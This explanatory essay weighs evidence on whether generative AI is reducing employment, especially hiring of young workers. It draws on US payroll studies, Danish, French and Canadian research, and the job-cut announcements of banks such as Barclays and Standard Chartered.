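US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing is more expensive. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, mostly have low AI exposure, and the gap continued to widen long after rates had peaked. The adjustment for interest rates is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because it uses a measure from before 2020 that mainly captures their effect on industries that make goods and may miss their effect on office jobs.

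Technology firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back, but leaving them out reduces the gap only a little. The exposed occupations as a whole also did unusually well during the pandemic, so their later decline could be a return to normal. Compared with 2018 and 2019, the position of young workers in the most exposed occupations had improved by about 13 points by mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. The fall had erased the earlier gain by around November 2022, and it then took these workers about 17 points below where they had started.

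This reply is convincing for the later years but less so for 2023. According to the dashboard, an earlier version of the study with the fullest set of controls found a statistically significant decline only from 2024. The 19 percent figure covers the whole period since November 2022, so it includes earlier falls that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks probably had causes other than AI.

Offshoring can also shrink American payrolls. A company that moves its call centre from Ohio to Manila cuts its American payroll just as it would if it had replaced the workers with a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations that people cannot do from home, such as teller, receptionist and filing clerk, which are hard to send abroad. Offshoring therefore cannot explain the whole gap, but it could still explain losses in customer service, where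 agents can work almost anywhere.

Beginners may learn less when they work remotely and rarely see their colleagues, which would make them less attractive to hire. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP records, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records, and they defined juniors by role, while the ADP study defined them by age.

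A general fall in hiring could explain why the number of young workers fell more in exposed jobs. These jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later. When firms everywhere hire less, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds falls more in these jobs than in jobs people enter at 18. However, the researchers found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, and among people aged 18 to 21.

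The estimate roughly halves when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Graduates whose studies the pandemic disrupted may be less well prepared, which would hurt occupations that depend on them even without AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can hardly separate these explanations, because no more than 35 percent of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

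They also compared young workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that touches all of a firm's staff, such as a bad year for sales. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed fifth and by about 10 percent in the next fifth. These estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method after the researchers improved their data processing.

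The American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, is a useful check on the ADP sample. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap in the survey was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 in the ADP records. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP records. Banks belong to this group, so the ADP study is a better guide to them than to the economy as a whole.

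In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing these changes. The evidence suggests that AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap since 2024 but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Denmark, France and Canada

Comparing people and workplaces that use AI with those that do not is a more direct test of cause. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard made this comparison in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, then linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay. Using difference-in-differences, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and they could rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's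 release. The same was true of intensive users, early adopters and early-career jobs.

Humlum and Vestergaard changed the emphasis of a later version and retitled it *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They found that Danish employers had reorganised tasks and created new ones, such as checking what AI produces. Workers who used chatbots had moved into better-paid occupations, though too few of them to change average earnings. Job counts don't show this kind of change. American secretaries, for example, kept their title between the 1970s and 1990s while their work changed.

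The Danish result does not rule out the American one, because a limit of 2 percent for the average worker is compatible with a shortfall of just under 1 percent of all employment. The Danish data also end at about the time the American decline became clear. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark as in the United States, and that it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This is harder to reconcile with AI as the cause, since young workers should then have lost more ground at the firms that promoted it.

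There are two possible answers to this objection. Staff may use chatbots at firms that do not encourage them, making the two groups of firms more alike, and a firm may stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ in other ways. The two studies disagree on the comparison between adopters and non-adopters, which matters most, and neither settles it.

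The French evidence falls between the American and Danish evidence. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, since the end of 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the tasks. Fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published these findings in October 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

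Hiring can fall this way while headcount stays the same. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees usually hires 150 people a year and loses 150. If only 120 leave next year and the firm hires 120, it still has 1,000 employees, but there are 30 fewer openings. Young people lose most because they are the ones looking for a first permanent job. The French study's findings therefore match the American study's on hiring and the Danish study's on headcount.

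The French figures do not rule out remote work as the cause either. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office jobs, and notes that the more an occupation allows remote work, the easier it is to automate. Because the two are so closely linked, comparing occupations can hardly separate the effect of remote work from that of automation.

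Hiring of young people has also declined in Canada, but Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

The total number of jobs has not clearly changed elsewhere in Europe either. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) describes two European Central Bank economists' analysis of how AI use and investment affect hiring and firing.

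French companies expect this to change. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions. Over the next three years, firms expect higher productivity, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their selling prices. These forecasts are consistent, since in the headcount formula a tool that saves hours without lowering prices always reduces jobs.

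### Four questions about an announcement

None of these studies can show why a bank cut a particular job, but readers can still test a company's explanation by asking four questions.

| Question | Signs that AI was the cause | Signs of another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks did the lost jobs consist of? | The company names tasks that its software now does | The cuts also hit work that the software cannot do |
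| Since when has this work been shrinking? | The hours needed per case fell soon after the tool arrived | The decline began years earlier and has not sped up |
| What replaced the workers? | A system in daily use, with results that the company can count | Colleagues, contractors, an office abroad or the customers themselves |
| Would the cut have come anyway? | Similar departments without the tool kept their staff | A merger, falling sales or an older savings target |

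The last question matters most, and a rough estimate is often possible:

Jobs lost to AI = actual fall − fall expected without AI

Suppose a bank's support department of 2,000 people had been shrinking by 5 percent a year before the bank bought its AI tools. At that rate, the department would lose 195 jobs over the next two years. If the bank announces 300 cuts over those two years and attributes them to AI, the tools can account for only about 105, and for fewer if the bank had other reasons to cut jobs faster.

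According to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, the most exposed industries. But DG Trésor adds that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons.

### Barclays

In October 2026 the British bank Barclays announced measures that would cut about 5,000 jobs. About 60 percent of the measures were in support functions. Call volumes had fallen by 10 percent and staff per branch by about 10 percent. The bank described AI as the "icing on the cake".

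Support functions include work that language models can do, such as matching payments to invoices and checking documents, and French firms use generative AI mainly in these functions. But support functions are an obvious target for cost-cutting with or without AI. If the posts are divided in the same way as the measures, about 3,000 of the 5,000 are in support functions. Judging AI's part in the cuts would require knowing how many of those posts are in, say, reconciliation and how many are in property management.

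Whether the fall in staff per branch is unusual depends on how long it took. In the United States, tellers per branch fell by 22 percent between 2010 and 2023, or about 1.9 percent a year, almost entirely before language models were in wide use. At that rate, a 10 percent fall takes more than five years. A fall that large within a year or two would suggest a new cause, though not necessarily AI.

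A chatbot can reduce the number of calls, but so can a better app, a clearer website or customers giving up. A 10 percent drop in calls is also likely to reduce the need for staff by less than 10 percent, because the easy calls tend to disappear first. In the example from the previous section, a simple call took five minutes and the average call eight. If the bank loses 10 percent of its calls and all of them are simple, its agents save about 6 percent of their time.

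The phrase "icing on the cake" suggests that Barclays would have made most of the cuts without AI. A company might play down AI to avoid a dispute with its staff, but bank investors like to hear about savings from AI, which Klarna promoted when it was preparing to sell shares. A modest claim is therefore more believable than a boast would be. The announcement is better evidence of a long move away from branches and phone calls than of displacement by language models, and the 5,000 posts do not belong in a count of jobs lost to AI, even if AI accounts for some of them.

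### Standard Chartered and the layoff counts

In 2026, Standard Chartered announced thousands of job cuts hours before the senior banker in Norman's account played down AI's effect on jobs. The announcement and the banker's view can both be right, because announced cuts are a plan and change employment only when the jobs are eliminated. We also can't answer any of the four questions from a bank-wide total. To test the plan, an outsider would need counts like those from Cabot Bank, which showed how many people a department needed for the same work before and after each change.

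The best-known count of announced job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It covers employers in the United States and sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gives. For 2025, the last complete year, it counted about 1.2 million cuts. Employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of them, or less than 5 percent.

Because the count relies on employers' explanations, it can be too high or too low. A company that wants to look modern may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway after a bad year, while another may write "restructuring" when a chatbot has taken over the work. Some announced cuts also never happen. Commonwealth Bank, for example, withdrew the 45 it had announced.

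The count of announced job cuts also misses the main change in the American and French records, which is that firms hire fewer young people. A call centre that shrinks by not replacing everyone who leaves has no dismissals to announce.
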